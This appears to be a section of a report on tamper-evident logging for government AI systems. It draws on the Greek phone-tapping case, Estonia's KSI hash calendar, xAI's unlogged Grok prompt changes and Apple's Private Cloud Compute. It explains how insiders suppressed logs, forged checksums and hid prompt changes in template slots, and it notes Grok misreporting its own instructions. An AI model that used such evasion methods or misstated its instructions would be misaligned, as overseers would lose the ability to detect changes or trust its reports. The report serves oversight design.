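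Between 4 and 10 August 2004, days before the Athens Olympics opened, the intruders installed their own software in three exchanges, and they added a fourth in October. The software, about 6,500 lines of code, altered 29 modules of the exchange's program. When an official made or received a call, the software used the exchange's built-in tapping function to send a copy to one of 14 "shadow" mobile phones that the intruders had registered since June. It also kept the tapped numbers out of the exchange's official register, hid its own modules from technicians and let the intruders give commands that the exchange did not log.

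Technicians normally compare checksums of the existing software before installing an update, which should have revealed the alterations. Prevelakis and Spinellis suspect that the intruders had also changed the command that displays the checksums so that it showed the values the technicians expected. Forethought's proposal to check a model's fingerprint regularly would have the same weakness if the server running the model also computed the fingerprint.

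### An undelivered text message

On 24 January 2005 the intruders updated their software and accidentally stopped the exchange from forwarding text messages from another phone company. The exchange automatically reported the failures, and Vodafone asked Ericsson to find the cause. Ericsson's engineers examined the exchange's periodic snapshots, which are copies of all its programs and data, kept mainly to help with repairs. They found the tapped numbers, and then the rogue programs. Investigators could work out from older snapshots when the taps had been running and who had called whom, but not what anyone had said.

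Prevelakis and Spinellis conclude that "it's almost impossible to hide secrets in somebody else's system." That seems too confident, since these intruders stayed hidden for more than five months and gave themselves away by a programming mistake. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin drew a more useful lesson in *The Greek Cellphone Tapping Scandal* (2007), which is that everyone who designs or runs a system should take logging seriously, including people outside security, because the logs that matter in an investigation may have had no security purpose. A government AI system also produces error reports and computing bills, which are worth keeping for the same reason.

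### The evidence that disappeared

Ericsson told Vodafone about the rogue software on 4 March. Vodafone's technicians isolated it on 7 March, and on 8 March the chief executive, Giorgos Koronias, ordered them to remove it. If they had left it running, the police might have located the shadow phones. Prevelakis and Spinellis think deactivating the software almost certainly warned the intruders, although in their timeline the shadow phones made no calls after 4 March.

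Koronias took the matter to the prime minister's office on 10 March, bypassing the police and ADAE, the independent authority for the privacy of communications. The public heard the details almost eleven months later, at a government press conference. The authorities could have seized the affected equipment but apparently feared disrupting the phone network, so they relied on interviews and whatever Vodafone gave them.

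Meanwhile, much of the evidence disappeared. The table lists four kinds of record and what might have been different if Vodafone had hashed its logs and regularly sent copies to an outside body.

| Record | What happened to it | Effect of a hashed log with outside copies |
|---|---|---|
| Commands given to the exchanges | The rogue software could suspend logging, and Vodafone kept the log for only five days | None for commands that the exchange never logged, though traces of the installation might have survived |
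| Logins to the servers that control the exchanges | An upgrade in July 2005 wiped two of the three servers, and Vodafone had no backups | The outside copies would have survived |
| Visitors to the exchanges | Vodafone destroyed the sign-in books for the period when the intruders changed their software | The outside copies would have survived if the guards had kept the list electronically |
| Snapshots of the exchanges | Ericsson had them and found the taps | Hashes made at the time could have proved that nobody had edited them since |

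Hashes alone would not have preserved any of these records. If ADAE had held only a daily root hash, it could have established in July 2005 that the login records were gone, but it could not have restored any of them. Vodafone deleted its command log after five days because billing data needed the disk space. A government agency's change log is much smaller, so the agency could not use the same excuse.

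Investigators never established who the intruders were or how many calls they recorded. A state report found that the last person to access the exchange before the text-message fault had a visitor's badge, but by then Vodafone had destroyed the sign-in books. One of the four exchanges stood on the campus of Intracom, a Greek company that wrote software for Ericsson's exchanges. Intracom's gate register survived, but it did not cover Intracom's own staff. Costas Tsalikidis, who was in charge of network planning at Vodafone Greece, died on 9 March 2005 in an apparent suicide. His family questioned that, and nobody has found a connection between his death and the taps. As of July 2007, the police had made no arrests (The Register, 2007).

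ADAE fined Vodafone €76 million in December 2006 for failing to protect its network. Vodafone called the penalty "illegal, unfair and totally groundless", as EDRi's *Wiretapping scandal in Greece ends with record fine* reports. *Vodafone Hellas fined over tapping* (Belic, 2007) reports that the telecoms regulator fined the company another €19.1 million in October 2007. Prevelakis and Spinellis argue that punishing the phone company when nobody can find the culprits teaches other companies to hide break-ins. An agency that discovers tampering in its own AI system would also be tempted to hide it, particularly if its minister expects to take the blame.

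### Suppression at the source

The exchange's failure to record the intruders' commands is the hardest part of the Greek case for any tamper-evident log to address. Even if Vodafone had kept its command log as a hash chain and given every new hash to ADAE, the chain would have held only the technicians' ordinary commands, and the intruders would have had no need to rewrite it.

If a system has to send a signal every minute, an outside party can notice when its log stops, as DigiNotar's did for eight hours. But software that controls the whole machine can keep sending the signal while leaving selected commands out of the log. The intruders in Athens had that much control over the exchanges.

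Prevelakis and Spinellis therefore look for evidence that such software cannot alter. They suggest a separate monitoring computer that runs its own programs, and regular audits of the snapshots. They also note that calls to the shadow phones coincided with calls to and from the officials, so a statistical analysis of the call records might have revealed the pattern. Phone companies already ran similar analyses for marketing. They judge that Ericsson and Vodafone had enough information to discover the intrusion long before the text messages failed.

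For a government AI system, the equivalent is to have another machine check which model, system prompt and routing rules are in use and compare them with the latest authorised entries in the change log. A mismatch would reveal a change that was never logged.

### Estonia's hash calendar

In the spring of 2007, floods of internet traffic knocked the websites of Estonian ministries, banks and newspapers offline. Osula (2019), in *Blockchain in Estonia & Project PRIVILEDGE H2020*, describes this as the world's first coordinated cyberattack on a state. The attackers did not falsify records, but someone could also secretly edit the property titles and court files that a country keeps on computers. That year, the company Guardtime set out to build a system that would detect such edits.

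The result, *keyless signature infrastructure* (KSI), went into use in 2012 with the state's inheritance register, according to a PwC report quoted by ForkLog. SiliconANGLE's *Estonia partners with Guardtime to secure 1 million health records with blockchain* (2016) reported a plan to extend it to a million patients' records. Guardtime also lists the property, population and business registers, the digital court system, and the official publications of laws and state announcements.

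In outline, the service works like this:

1. A register computes the hash of a record and sends only the hash.
2. The service collects the hashes that arrive in the same second into one Merkle tree and computes the root.
3. It adds that root to a second, permanent tree, the *calendar*, which grows by one entry every second.
4. The register gets back a token containing the hashes that lead from its record to that second's root, and from there to a root of the calendar.
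5. A newspaper prints a hash that sums up the calendar so far.

Years later, anyone with the record, its token and the newspaper can recompute the hashes and see whether they lead to the printed value. If a clerk has changed even one character of the record, they won't. Even with a million records a second and a calendar with one entry per second for twenty years, a token needs at most 50 hashes, or 1,600 bytes.

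Guardtime's service statement describes the tree for each second and the calendar. The printing protects against the operator, because even someone who controlled every computer in the system would have to alter tens of thousands of newspapers to hide a rewrite, according to Digital Trends. Print also prevents a split view, because all readers of an edition see the same value. Its advantage over digital witnesses is that no government can withdraw a paper from people's homes. The drawback is the delay between printings. Until the next one, a token can carry a signed record from the service instead, so anyone who checks a recent entry has to trust a key, and a dishonest operator could still try to rewrite anything recorded since the last edition.

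### Why KSI is not a blockchain in the usual sense

Estonia and Guardtime both market KSI as a blockchain, which invites confusion with Bitcoin. Thousands of computers whose owners do not trust each other keep copies of Bitcoin's ledger, and its rules determine how they agree on the next block. KSI needs no such agreement because the service builds the trees itself, and the printed hashes make it possible to catch the service if it later changes the trees. Gerard complains in *Estonia’s smartcard security problem is probably not blockchain-related* that the official publicity is "long on hype, short on detail" and notes that KSI limits who can take part.

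Gerard is also sceptical of the claim that KSI can handle 10^12 items a second, far more than any ordinary database. The rate is less implausible for a hash tree, because a trillion entries need only 40 levels, many computers can share the work, and the centre has to process only the topmost hashes. But the service achieves this without receiving or storing the records themselves, so outsiders can't search them for suspicious entries the way monitors search web certificates.

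A token proves that a record with a particular hash existed by a particular second and has not changed since. It does not prove that the record was true when it was written, or that the official who wrote it had the authority. It also doesn't prevent deletion. The calendar holds one root per second and no list of the records beneath it, so outsiders could not tell if an agency destroyed a record along with its token. The register must also link its entries to each other, for example in a hash chain, before it sends the hashes, so that missing records can be detected.

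Civic Tech Field Guide's *KSI Blockchain* repeats the official claim that even the government cannot manipulate the data and get away with it. The claim is fair for a record that has a token, provided somebody checks it, but does not apply to a record that an agency never submitted.

### Letting citizens read the log

Estonian agencies exchange information over a network called X-Road. A service on the state's web portal, the *data tracker* (in Estonian, *andmejälgija*), also shows people which bodies have looked up their data, when and why. People have a reason to read these entries and can often judge whether a lookup made sense. A woman who sees a query from a clinic she has never visited may notice a problem that a professional auditor would miss.

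The tracker can show only the lookups that databases report to it. In July 2026, justice ministry officials wrote in a memorandum on a draft law that joining the tracker was still voluntary and that only a small share of databases had done so (Sepp, Aas, Jakobson and colleagues (2026), *Avaliku teabe seaduse ja teiste seaduste muutmise seaduse eelnõu seletuskiri*). The draft would make joining compulsory for state databases, and the state's Information System Authority would check compliance. It lists exceptions, and an agency that relies on one would have to give reasons.

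Expense does not explain the low take-up. Agencies that had joined told the ministry that it took between 100 and 820 hours of development, and the work cost €6,000 for the forest register. Most of the agencies that replied called the process neither complicated nor costly. These figures come from Logussov's memorandum to a separate bill on bank data, *Täitemenetluse seadustiku ning tsiviilkohtumenetluse seadustiku ja täitemenetluse seadustiku rakendamise seaduse muutmise seadus*. Estonian agencies seem to have behaved much like publishers on Hugging Face, few of whom sign their models when signing is optional.

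Even compulsory membership could leave gaps, depending on which lookups the tracker must record. In *Arvamuse avaldamine avaliku teabe seaduse muutmise seaduse väljatöötamiskavatsusele* (2025), the finance ministry's IT centre, RmIT, argued that the tracker should cover lookups by agencies' own officials as well as queries made over X-Road. Officials can open files in their agency's own database without using X-Road, and much insider snooping happens this way.

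### The bank statements

The best-documented gap concerns bank accounts. Estonia's enforcement register, which opened on 1 January 2024, passes queries from public authorities to banks, and the answers can include a customer's full transaction history. ERR News' *Justice chancellor* reported in 2025 that every agency with access to the older system automatically received access to the new one. By the end of February 2025, agencies had sent tens of thousands of queries.

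Estonia's chancellor of justice, Ülle Madise, is an independent official who examines whether the country's authorities respect the constitution. ERR News' *Reform MP* reports that her office inspected the register and found that agencies had been using it to obtain bank secrets without a proper legal basis. According to an ERR headline from July 2025, 2,000 bank statements were viewed without a legal basis (European Ombudsman's *Chancellor of Justice on Aktuaalne Kaamera, 02.07.2025* (2025)).

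The account holders could not have found this in the data tracker. Logussov explains that the register only forwards bank queries and keeps the data about each one for 30 days. The purpose and legal basis of each query are stored in the querying agency's system, which the register's operators cannot access. This happened without any log tampering, because the designers had automated the queries but not connected them to the tracker. An inspector uncovered the problem.

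The government responded with a bill that requires an agency to link its own system to the tracker before it can use the register, and to report the bank queries it makes. The bill set 23 February 2026 as the start date but gave the police and the Internal Security Service until 1 October. Parliament appears to have passed it on time, since the previous version of the Riigikogu's *Code of Civil Procedure and Code of Enforcement Procedure Implementation Act* (2005) expired on 22 February.

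In *Täitmisregister ja andmejälgija* (2025), a letter to the justice minister, Madise had asked that the tracker show queries as fully as possible. The bill nevertheless allows wide exceptions. When the government introduced it, four kinds of user were querying banks through the register: the police, the Internal Security Service, the Foreign Intelligence Service and bailiffs. The bill exempts security agencies when they carry out their statutory tasks. Other authorities may delay or withhold an entry where the law allows it, for instance during a criminal investigation. The authority that made the query decides whether an exception applies.

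Some of this secrecy is unavoidable, because a suspect who sees a police query may empty the account. But the same bodies could misuse the queries and then keep them off the tracker. An agency could reduce this risk by submitting the hash of every withheld entry to KSI at the time of the query. It could later show the entry to an inspector, or to the customer once the investigation is over, and prove that nobody had rewritten the stated reason since the query. The method would still depend on the agency submitting the hash.

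### Finding what is missing

In Greece, the telephone exchanges never created the log entries investigators most needed. Estonia's system can protect an entry very well once it arrives, but it relies on each agency to send it.

Estonia does have a way to look for missing entries, because a bank receives each query. The register's rules require the agency to give the bank the query's purpose, its legal basis and a reference to the case. An inspector could ask the banks how many queries they had received from each agency and compare the totals with the entries that the agency had published or withheld. A difference would reveal a missing entry even if the agency's log was internally flawless. Vodafone gave up a similar check when it ran exchanges that could tap phones but did not run the program that listed the requests.

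Some administrative changes to an AI system also involve two parties that can each keep a record. If the vendor logs every model it delivers and the agency logs every model it installs, someone who wants to hide a replacement has to falsify both logs. The vendor has no record of an edit to the system prompt on the agency's own server, so the agency's overseers would have to create the second record by having a machine outside the administrators' control read and record the prompt in use.

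## Grok's published prompts and the changes they missed

When an operator edits a system prompt on its own server, there is no second record of the change unless somebody arranges one. In May 2025, after an employee changed the system prompt of its chatbot Grok without permission, Elon Musk's AI company xAI began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub, a code-sharing website, to give the public such a record. Less than two months later, xAI blamed a burst of antisemitic posts by Grok on instructions that had never appeared there.

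### The changes of 2025

In February 2025, users of the social network X found a line in Grok's system prompt that told it to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". They could find it because xAI deliberately let users read the prompt. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reports that Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder, said an employee had added the line without asking anyone and that Musk was not involved. Babuschkin identified the employee only as someone from OpenAI who had not yet absorbed xAI's culture. The company removed the line after people pointed it out.

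Babuschkin thought this showed that "the system is working as it should". He had a point, since outsiders had read the instructions and got an improper one removed. But nothing had stopped one employee from changing what a public chatbot said about the company's owner. Nolan's report gives no date for the change, so it is unclear how long users took to find it.

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, an employee changed the prompt of the Grok account that replies to people on X. The account began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated conversations. One was about a baseball player's salary and another about how often HBO had renamed its streaming service, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. Aric Toler, a New York Times reporter, documented the pattern the same day. It lasted several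 hours, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*.

xAI posted an explanation late the next day, Newsday (2025) reports. The employee had got round the existing review of prompt changes. In the statement, which VentureBeat quotes at length, xAI promised to publish the prompts so that people could comment on every change, to stop employees from changing them without review, and to have a team watching Grok's answers around the clock. It also promised a changelog, according to *xAI blames Grok’s obsession with white genocide on an ‘unauthorized modification’*. It did not name the employee or mention any consequences.

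xAI made the next notable change openly. On Sunday 6 July it added lines to the published prompt telling Grok to assume that opinions from the media are biased, and not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated, as *xAI updated Grok to be more ‘politically incorrect’* reports. By Tuesday morning Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*, was quoting Lucas Hansen of the non-profit CivAI, who connected the new wording with a shift in Grok's answers.

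Late on Monday evening, however, xAI had also updated some of the code that supplies Grok's instructions. On Tuesday Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". According to xAI's later account, reported in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), staff noticed the posts on Tuesday morning, and the update had been live for 16 hours when the company disabled the replies. That was slow for a company that had recently promised round-the-clock monitoring. xAI again named nobody responsible, but said the update had brought back old instructions, including one to match the tone of the post Grok was answering and another describing Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".

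| Change in 2025 | What exposed it | How quickly | Person named | In the public repository |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February: sources on Musk and Trump | Users read the prompt | Unknown | No, only "an ex-OpenAI employee" | The repository did not exist yet |
| 14 May: "white genocide" | Odd answers on X | Same day | No | The repository did not exist yet |
| 6 July: media bias and political incorrectness | The published prompt, along with shifted answers | Within two days | No | Yes |
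| 7 July: old instructions restored | Odd answers on X | Next morning | No | No |

xAI presumably knew who was responsible in February and May, but the public learned only what the company chose to disclose.

### A record that pointed to the wrong lines

In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison checked xAI's explanation against the published history and found that the line about offending people was missing. He concluded that staff were updating the repository by hand and that this was "clearly not adequate for the job". He suggested that xAI make the repository update automatically whenever a new prompt went live.

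The gap also misled careful readers of the record. On 10 July, before xAI had explained the antisemitic posts, Willison guessed that the published lines about biased media and political incorrectness had caused them. His guess was sensible given the available evidence, and xAI itself had removed the "politically incorrect" line on 8 July, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). But the company later blamed different lines, which only its staff could have known about. An incomplete log can be worse than an obviously missing one, because investigators may stop looking once they find a plausible entry.

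Outsiders can't confirm xAI's explanation either. Willison (2025) introduced the statement as Grok's account "presumably trying to explain Mecha-Hitler". xAI said it had run experiments to isolate the three lines it blamed, but readers had only its word for the result. The programmer Ian Bicking objected that changing the prompt does not push other companies' models into Nazism, so something about Grok's training probably contributed too.

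The published prompts were still a useful change log when xAI used the repository. The New York Times used old prompts to recreate earlier versions of Grok and asked them 41 political questions, as The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* describes. By 11 July, xAI's changes had moved the answers to the right on more than half of the questions. The newspaper needed a history of the prompts for this comparison, and its reconstructions are only as accurate as that history. On 15 July, xAI also published two small corrections to Grok 4, and Willison (2025) could see that staff later added the words "even when asked" to one of them.

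### Why the published prompt can differ from the live one

GitHub offers decent protection against rewriting old entries. Git, the software behind it, stores every version under a hash that covers the version before, much like the hash chain described earlier. The public had made about 500 copies of xAI's prompt repository by September 2026, and an altered old entry would have conflicted with any copy that contained the original. The July instructions were missing because nobody had added them to the repository.

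Nothing forced xAI's staff to publish changes to Grok's prompts. A web browser rejects a certificate that comes without receipts from public logs, but Grok's servers run whatever prompt xAI gives them, whether or not the same text is on GitHub. Publishing was an extra task for staff after a change had taken effect, and an employee willing to bypass a mandatory review would be unlikely to do it.

Even a repository that xAI updated automatically could leave out important instructions, because its files are templates. *Grok 和 Claude 的 prompt 提示词学习* (大林AI, 2025) reproduces one of these templates, which includes certain lines only when search or memory is on. The template also has an empty slot called "dynamic_prompt" that software fills in when somebody uses Grok, and a reader of the template cannot tell what goes there.

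Suppose a ministry publishes a template for its office assistant with a slot for "daily notices". An administrator fills the slot with an instruction to describe the coming emergency decree as lawful. The assistant's instructions have changed, but the template and its hash have not. To record the change, the ministry would also have to log the slot's contents or, better, the finished text that reaches the model.

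Finished prompts can also vary from person to person. In late 2024 Grok's prompt began with the user's name, X handle and location, according to the security researcher Johann Rehberger, whom Willison quotes. Rehberger showed that an attacker could use these details to write hidden instructions that affected only a particular person or place. Someone with administrative access could add such instructions more directly, and an auditor who tested the system from an ordinary account would see nothing unusual.

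Asking a model about its instructions is unreliable. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that during the May incident Grok told some users it had instructions to treat "white genocide" as real. But when CNBC asked whether xAI had programmed it to promote the idea, Grok answered no. A model can reproduce its prompt correctly, as seems to have happened in February, but it can also invent an answer or follow an instruction to keep the prompt secret. X also appears to have deleted many of Grok's replies from the day of the May incident, removing another source of evidence.

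Some changes never touch the prompt. The Decoder describes tests from April 2025 in which Grok no longer called Musk and Trump leading sources of disinformation, although xAI said that the prompt was unchanged. The Decoder suspected that xAI had adjusted the model in some other way. Different search results could also have changed the answers, and the tests cannot show which explanation is right. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports a second case from July, when users noticed that Grok 4 looked up Musk's opinions before answering questions on controversial topics. xAI then wrote in the prompt that a fix to the underlying model was coming. A prompt repository would record that statement but not the fix itself.

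xAI's later safety documents do not fill these gaps. Chan, in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, points out that its risk management framework of 20 August 2025 describes no measures to prevent unauthorised changes to the system prompt, even though the company had promised such measures in May. Chan, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, suggests that developers could use hardware attestation to let outsiders verify that the prompt in use matches the published one, perhaps at some cost in speed.

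### The repository in 2026

A GitHub listing from September 2026 shows that the prompt repository was last updated on 18 November 2025. The company, by then called SpaceXAI, was still using GitHub and had updated three of its other repositories on 10 September 2026. (It has since changed its name again, to SpaceXSI, the name used in *A Grok vibe-coding agent leaked sensitive SpaceXSI data* (Dent, 2026).) Updates had been irregular before, and an earlier listing by xAI shows none between 2 September and at least late October 2025.

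During those ten months the company released new models, including Grok 4.6, which arrived in GitHub's coding assistant in August (Tech Dev Notes, 2026). At least one Grok prompt very likely changed in that time. Outsiders went back to extracting prompts themselves, and the public collection *System Prompts Leaks* has some for Grok 4.2.

In July 2026 the company published the code and prompts of its coding agent, Grok Build, after users discovered that the program could upload entire folders of their files. Willison found that it had released everything as a single version, so readers could inspect the current prompts but had no record of earlier changes.

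The lack of updates to the main repository could in principle mean that no prompt had changed, and no public statement contradicts that. There is a similar doubt about the edit log of Grokipedia, the company's AI-written encyclopedia, where decisions on edits fell to almost zero around 24 April 2026, according to Lawfare. If outsiders had expected a new root every day, either lapse would have been obvious.

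### Anthropic's prompt history

Willison (2026) reports in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* that, as of April 2026, Anthropic was the only major AI lab that published the system prompts of its chat products. Anthropic's dated archive goes back to July 2024 and shows changes to models already in use as well as prompts for new ones. For example, Willison notes that on 19 November 2025 Anthropic added a passage to the prompts of two existing Claude models saying that Claude need not apologise to abusive users.

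The archive leaves out the descriptions of Claude's tools. Willison asked Claude for a list and got 23, including tools for running commands and searching past conversations. Tools largely determine what a system can do, so a government log with the same omission would not show that an administrator had connected an assistant to a police database. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that assesses AI companies' safety practices, points out that the published prompts also do not apply when other organisations use Claude through Anthropic's programming interface (API).

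Anthropic publishes the history as an ordinary web page. To make versions easier to compare, Willison had Claude turn the page into a Git history, with invented commit dates that match when each version was published. Although harmless and openly disclosed, these dates show that Git records whatever date an author enters. Git can reveal that someone rewrote an old version, but proving when that version first existed requires an outside timestamp, such as the ones Estonia's registers obtain.

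Anthropic's record has been kept for longer than xAI's and is more informative. But it has the same basic weakness, because outsiders have to trust that the published text is what the company runs.

### The versions that governments use

The Pentagon has selected xAI as a supplier for GenAI.mil, its AI platform for about three million personnel, according to the software company ClickUp. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reports that an earlier partnership with the US government fell apart after the "MechaHitler" posts.

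The public prompts do not appear to cover government use. Late in 2025 the Future of Life Institute listed five sets of prompts in xAI's repository: those for Grok 4, Grok 3, the reply account on X, and a feature that explains posts, plus short prefixes for models that customers reach through the API. The list includes no government product and no entry for Grok's personas, one of which had instructions to convince users of conspiracy theories. The public learned of those instructions when Grok's website accidentally exposed them.

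The API prefixes may matter to an agency that builds its own service on Grok, but the agency or its contractor would then supply most of the instructions. The New York Times found that the business version of Grok, which runs without the editorial prompts, gave much more neutral answers than the one on X. A legislator would therefore learn little about a military version from even a perfect record of the public chatbot's prompt.

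An agency could also miss instructions added by its vendor. In August 2025, Willison found signs that OpenAI's GPT-5 received a hidden prompt even when a customer supplied its own through the API. The one he confirmed contained harmless information, such as the current date. But a customer that logged only its own prompt would not record what the vendor had added.

### Changes without odd answers

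The table lists only the four changes that came to light, so it is little help in estimating how many improper changes go unnoticed. The May change was unusually easy to detect because the instruction affected replies on all sorts of subjects, and Grok posted those replies where journalists could see them. If the instruction had applied only to questions about South Africa, Grok's answers would have been slanted but on topic. Some users would probably have complained, as they did about many of Grok's political answers, but they would have had much weaker evidence that someone had tampered with Grok.

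The February change is the best evidence that people can catch a subtler redirection. It made Grok leave out certain sources, which is harder to spot than an irrelevant speech, and users found the instruction itself. But it helped that Grok had a large audience already suspicious of its answers about its owner, and that users could read its prompt and were free to publish what they found.

Few of these conditions hold inside a government. Suppose an administrator instructs an interior ministry's AI assistant to leave complaints about one police unit out of its weekly summaries. Each summary would look normal to a minister who had never seen the complaints. The few officials who use the system may be unable to read its prompt, and secrecy rules may prevent them from showing its answers to anyone else. The change would probably be discovered only if someone compared the summaries with the original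 complaints or an independent party checked the prompt in use.

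## Apple's Private Cloud Compute: devices that refuse unlogged software

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* (PCC) is a cloud AI service in which users' devices check the servers first and send nothing to a server whose software is missing from a public log. It handles requests too demanding for the small AI models on an iPhone or Mac. Apple announced it in June 2024 and released it that October.

Apple wanted to protect privacy, so it was mainly worried about an engineer or intruder secretly making the servers copy what users send. Doing that requires altering the software that handles the requests, and a design that exposes this tampering can also expose other changes to the software.

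### One request, step by step

Suppose someone asks an iPhone to summarise a long email. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the company's first description of the design, explains what happens next:

1. Apple has already entered the hashes of its current server software in a public append-only log.
2. When a server starts, it hashes its software and runs only code that Apple has signed. These hashes are the server's *measurements*.
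3. The server's security hardware signs a statement containing the measurements and a public key for encrypting requests. This is *attestation*.
4. The iPhone receives statements from several servers. It checks the signatures and compares the measurements with the releases in the public log.
5. The iPhone encrypts the request so that only servers that passed the check can read it. It sends the request through another company's relay, which hides the user's internet address.
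6. A server decrypts the request, returns the summary and deletes the data.

The iPhone's rule in steps 4 and 5 is roughly:

encrypt to K only if Verify(c, s, m || K) is true and m is in L

Here m stands for the measurements, K for the server's encryption key, s for the signature on both, c for the certified key that checks the signature, and L for the list of logged releases. The signature has to cover K as well as m. Otherwise, as Mortensen (2025) points out in *The Unofficial Guide to Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, a server could present measurements that match a logged release but give the phone someone else's encryption key.

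Suppose an Apple engineer wants the servers to copy every request to an outside address. The servers will not run altered software that Apple has not signed. A colleague who controls the signing key can help the engineer get a server to start with the altered software, but the server's measurements will match nothing in the log, so iPhones will not send it requests. To receive any requests, the engineer and colleague must also log the altered software. Its hash then stays in the log permanently, and Apple has promised to publish the software itself.

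Browsers make certificate authorities log their certificates by refusing unlogged ones, and PCC applies the same kind of refusal to the software running on a server. At DigiNotar, Vodafone and xAI, changes worked just as well when nobody logged them. In PCC, if an insider keeps a change out of Apple's log, devices send no work to the server running it. For software that attestation measures, the log's completeness therefore does not depend on the honesty of the person making the change.

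### No remote access after the check

Checking a server's software at startup would be little use if an administrator could log in later and change it. Administrators of ordinary cloud services can usually do this through a *remote shell*, a program for typing commands to a distant machine. Apple left remote shells and debugging tools out of PCC servers, and the servers cannot load new code while running. This leaves no command line for intruders like those in Athens, or for Apple's own staff during an outage.

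The service is harder to run because only the kinds of log message that Apple has specified in advance can leave a server. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), a review by a security company, warned that these messages might not contain enough information for Apple's engineers to notice when a model's performance was getting worse.

Apple also tried to prevent attackers from targeting particular people. Its equipment assigns requests to servers without identifying who sent them, so someone who has corrupted one server cannot steer a chosen user's requests to it. The attacker would have to corrupt many servers, which is more likely to attract attention. A workplace system that gives employees different rights has to identify them, so it could use only part of this protection.

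### Publication within 90 days

Apple promised to publish every production version of the server software within 90 days of logging it, or sooner if the relevant software updates are available. It publishes the software as binaries, the compiled form that a computer runs, along with source code for some security-critical parts.

Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, from October 2024, introduced tools that let outsiders download the binaries, run them on a Mac and check that the log is append-only. Apple also offered rewards of up to $1 million for serious flaws, including up to $100,000 for a way to run code that the attestation does not cover. Paying outsiders to look for unlogged code is a good idea that a government could copy cheaply.

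Until Apple publishes a release, however, outsiders may have only its hash. The hash commits Apple to that release, so it cannot later publish an innocent version in its place. But iPhones can send requests to the new software immediately, and it may be three months before anyone independent sees it. That delay may be acceptable for a privacy flaw that Apple can fix and compensate users for, but a seizure of power could be complete within that time.

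Publication also does not make software safe. Mortensen distinguishes software that is in the log from software that someone has reviewed and accepted. An iPhone can automatically check that software is in the log, but reviewing it takes people with the skill and time to read binaries.

### Watching the hardware

An attestation is a signature, so it is only as trustworthy as the key that made it. Somebody who put a valid key into an ordinary computer could falsely attest that the computer was running any release they chose from the log. Mortensen gives the hypothetical example of a manufacturer that generates keys badly or puts the same one in every machine.

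Apple photographs the components of each server at high resolution during manufacture, seals the server and activates a switch that detects tampering. When the server reaches a data centre, several Apple teams check it again using independent sources of data. An observer with no ties to Apple monitors this process. The server does not receive the certificate that iPhones require until the process is complete.

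Apple did not name the observer in its announcement. The observer watches a server enter service, which offers little protection against someone who breaks into the building a year later. In its security analysis, Apple accepts that an attacker with physical access might defeat some of the hardware protections. It relies on such attacks being expensive and on the attacker being unable to choose whose requests reach the compromised server.

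### The extension to Google Cloud

In June 2026, Apple began extending PCC to machines it does not own. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* explains that the company's newest models use technology from Google's Gemini family and that the most demanding requests will run on Nvidia chips in Google's data centres. Apple alone still approves the software, and its devices will trust only software it has approved.

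Because Apple cannot supervise these machines as closely as its own, it keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google hardware that belongs to PCC. A server missing from the ledger is not part of the fleet, even if its chips are genuine. The ledger works as a change log for equipment, since anyone who secretly added or replaced a machine would have to falsify the ledger or leave a mismatch between it and the actual hardware.

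Apple also requires two independent *roots of trust*, from different manufacturers, for any component that could leak user data if compromised. A root of trust is the hardware that the rest of an attestation depends on. Google's servers contain security hardware from Intel, Nvidia and Google. According to InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time*, an attacker who compromised only one of these companies could not break the chain of checks. The rule fails if both manufacturers are corrupt or both have to obey the same government.

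In *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) add that Google and Apple have built an open-source version of the software beneath the protected part of each server, so that outsiders can inspect that layer too.

Apple wrote that PCC on Google Cloud would be "gradually ramping towards the complete set of protections" during a preview over the summer, but it did not list which protections were missing. It also promised an updated security guide later in the year. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to technology companies' documents, recorded a rewritten guide by 7 July. The new guide set out eight design principles in more detail, but its table of contents listed no section on Google Cloud.

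Jonathan Sandhu, a systems architect quoted by InfoQ, asked what would happen if a government made a demand of Google that Apple would have fought in court. Google could not comply by installing altered software, because iPhones would reject it. Google could give the government physical access to the machines, and the protection would then depend on the hardware. A government that could compel Apple would not need Google.

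### Apple on both sides of the check

Apple signs the server software, certifies the servers, runs the log and writes the iPhone code that checks all three. Trail of Bits concluded that attestation gives users only limited guarantees because Apple "effectively owns the attestation keys." *OpenPcc* (2026), which compares PCC with several other designs, makes the same objection to the original version on Apple's own chips, because Apple both operates the service and vouches for the hardware.

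If Apple were dishonest, it could log a harmful release and hope nobody examined it. It could issue an iPhone update that skips the check. Or it could create a split view by showing one person's iPhone a version of the log with an extra release. Researchers can check the log's consistency, and users can look up what their devices recorded about the servers, so there is some evidence outside Apple's control. But Apple's announcements don't mention independent witnesses who co-sign the log.

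PCC lacks the independence of web browsers, whose makers mostly check other organisations' certificates. It protects well against a few Apple employees acting alone, but much less well against Apple's management. In a government system, the minister or head of government holds the equivalent position, so whoever writes the checking software should answer to somebody else.

*OpenPcc* shows that part of this separation is technically possible. Its developers built an open prototype on Intel and Nvidia hardware, where the chip makers vouch for the machines and a different organisation runs the service. In tests with Llama-3 8B, a fairly small language model, their software added less than a tenth to the time the graphics chip spent on each request. Checking the attestation took a few milliseconds per request when the system reused recent results. The prototype also has *reproducible builds*,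 meaning anyone can compile the published source code and get exactly the binary that the server attests to. Google Cloud now offers software kits that let any organisation's app check a server's attestation before sending it a prompt, so the checking code need not come from the company that runs the servers.

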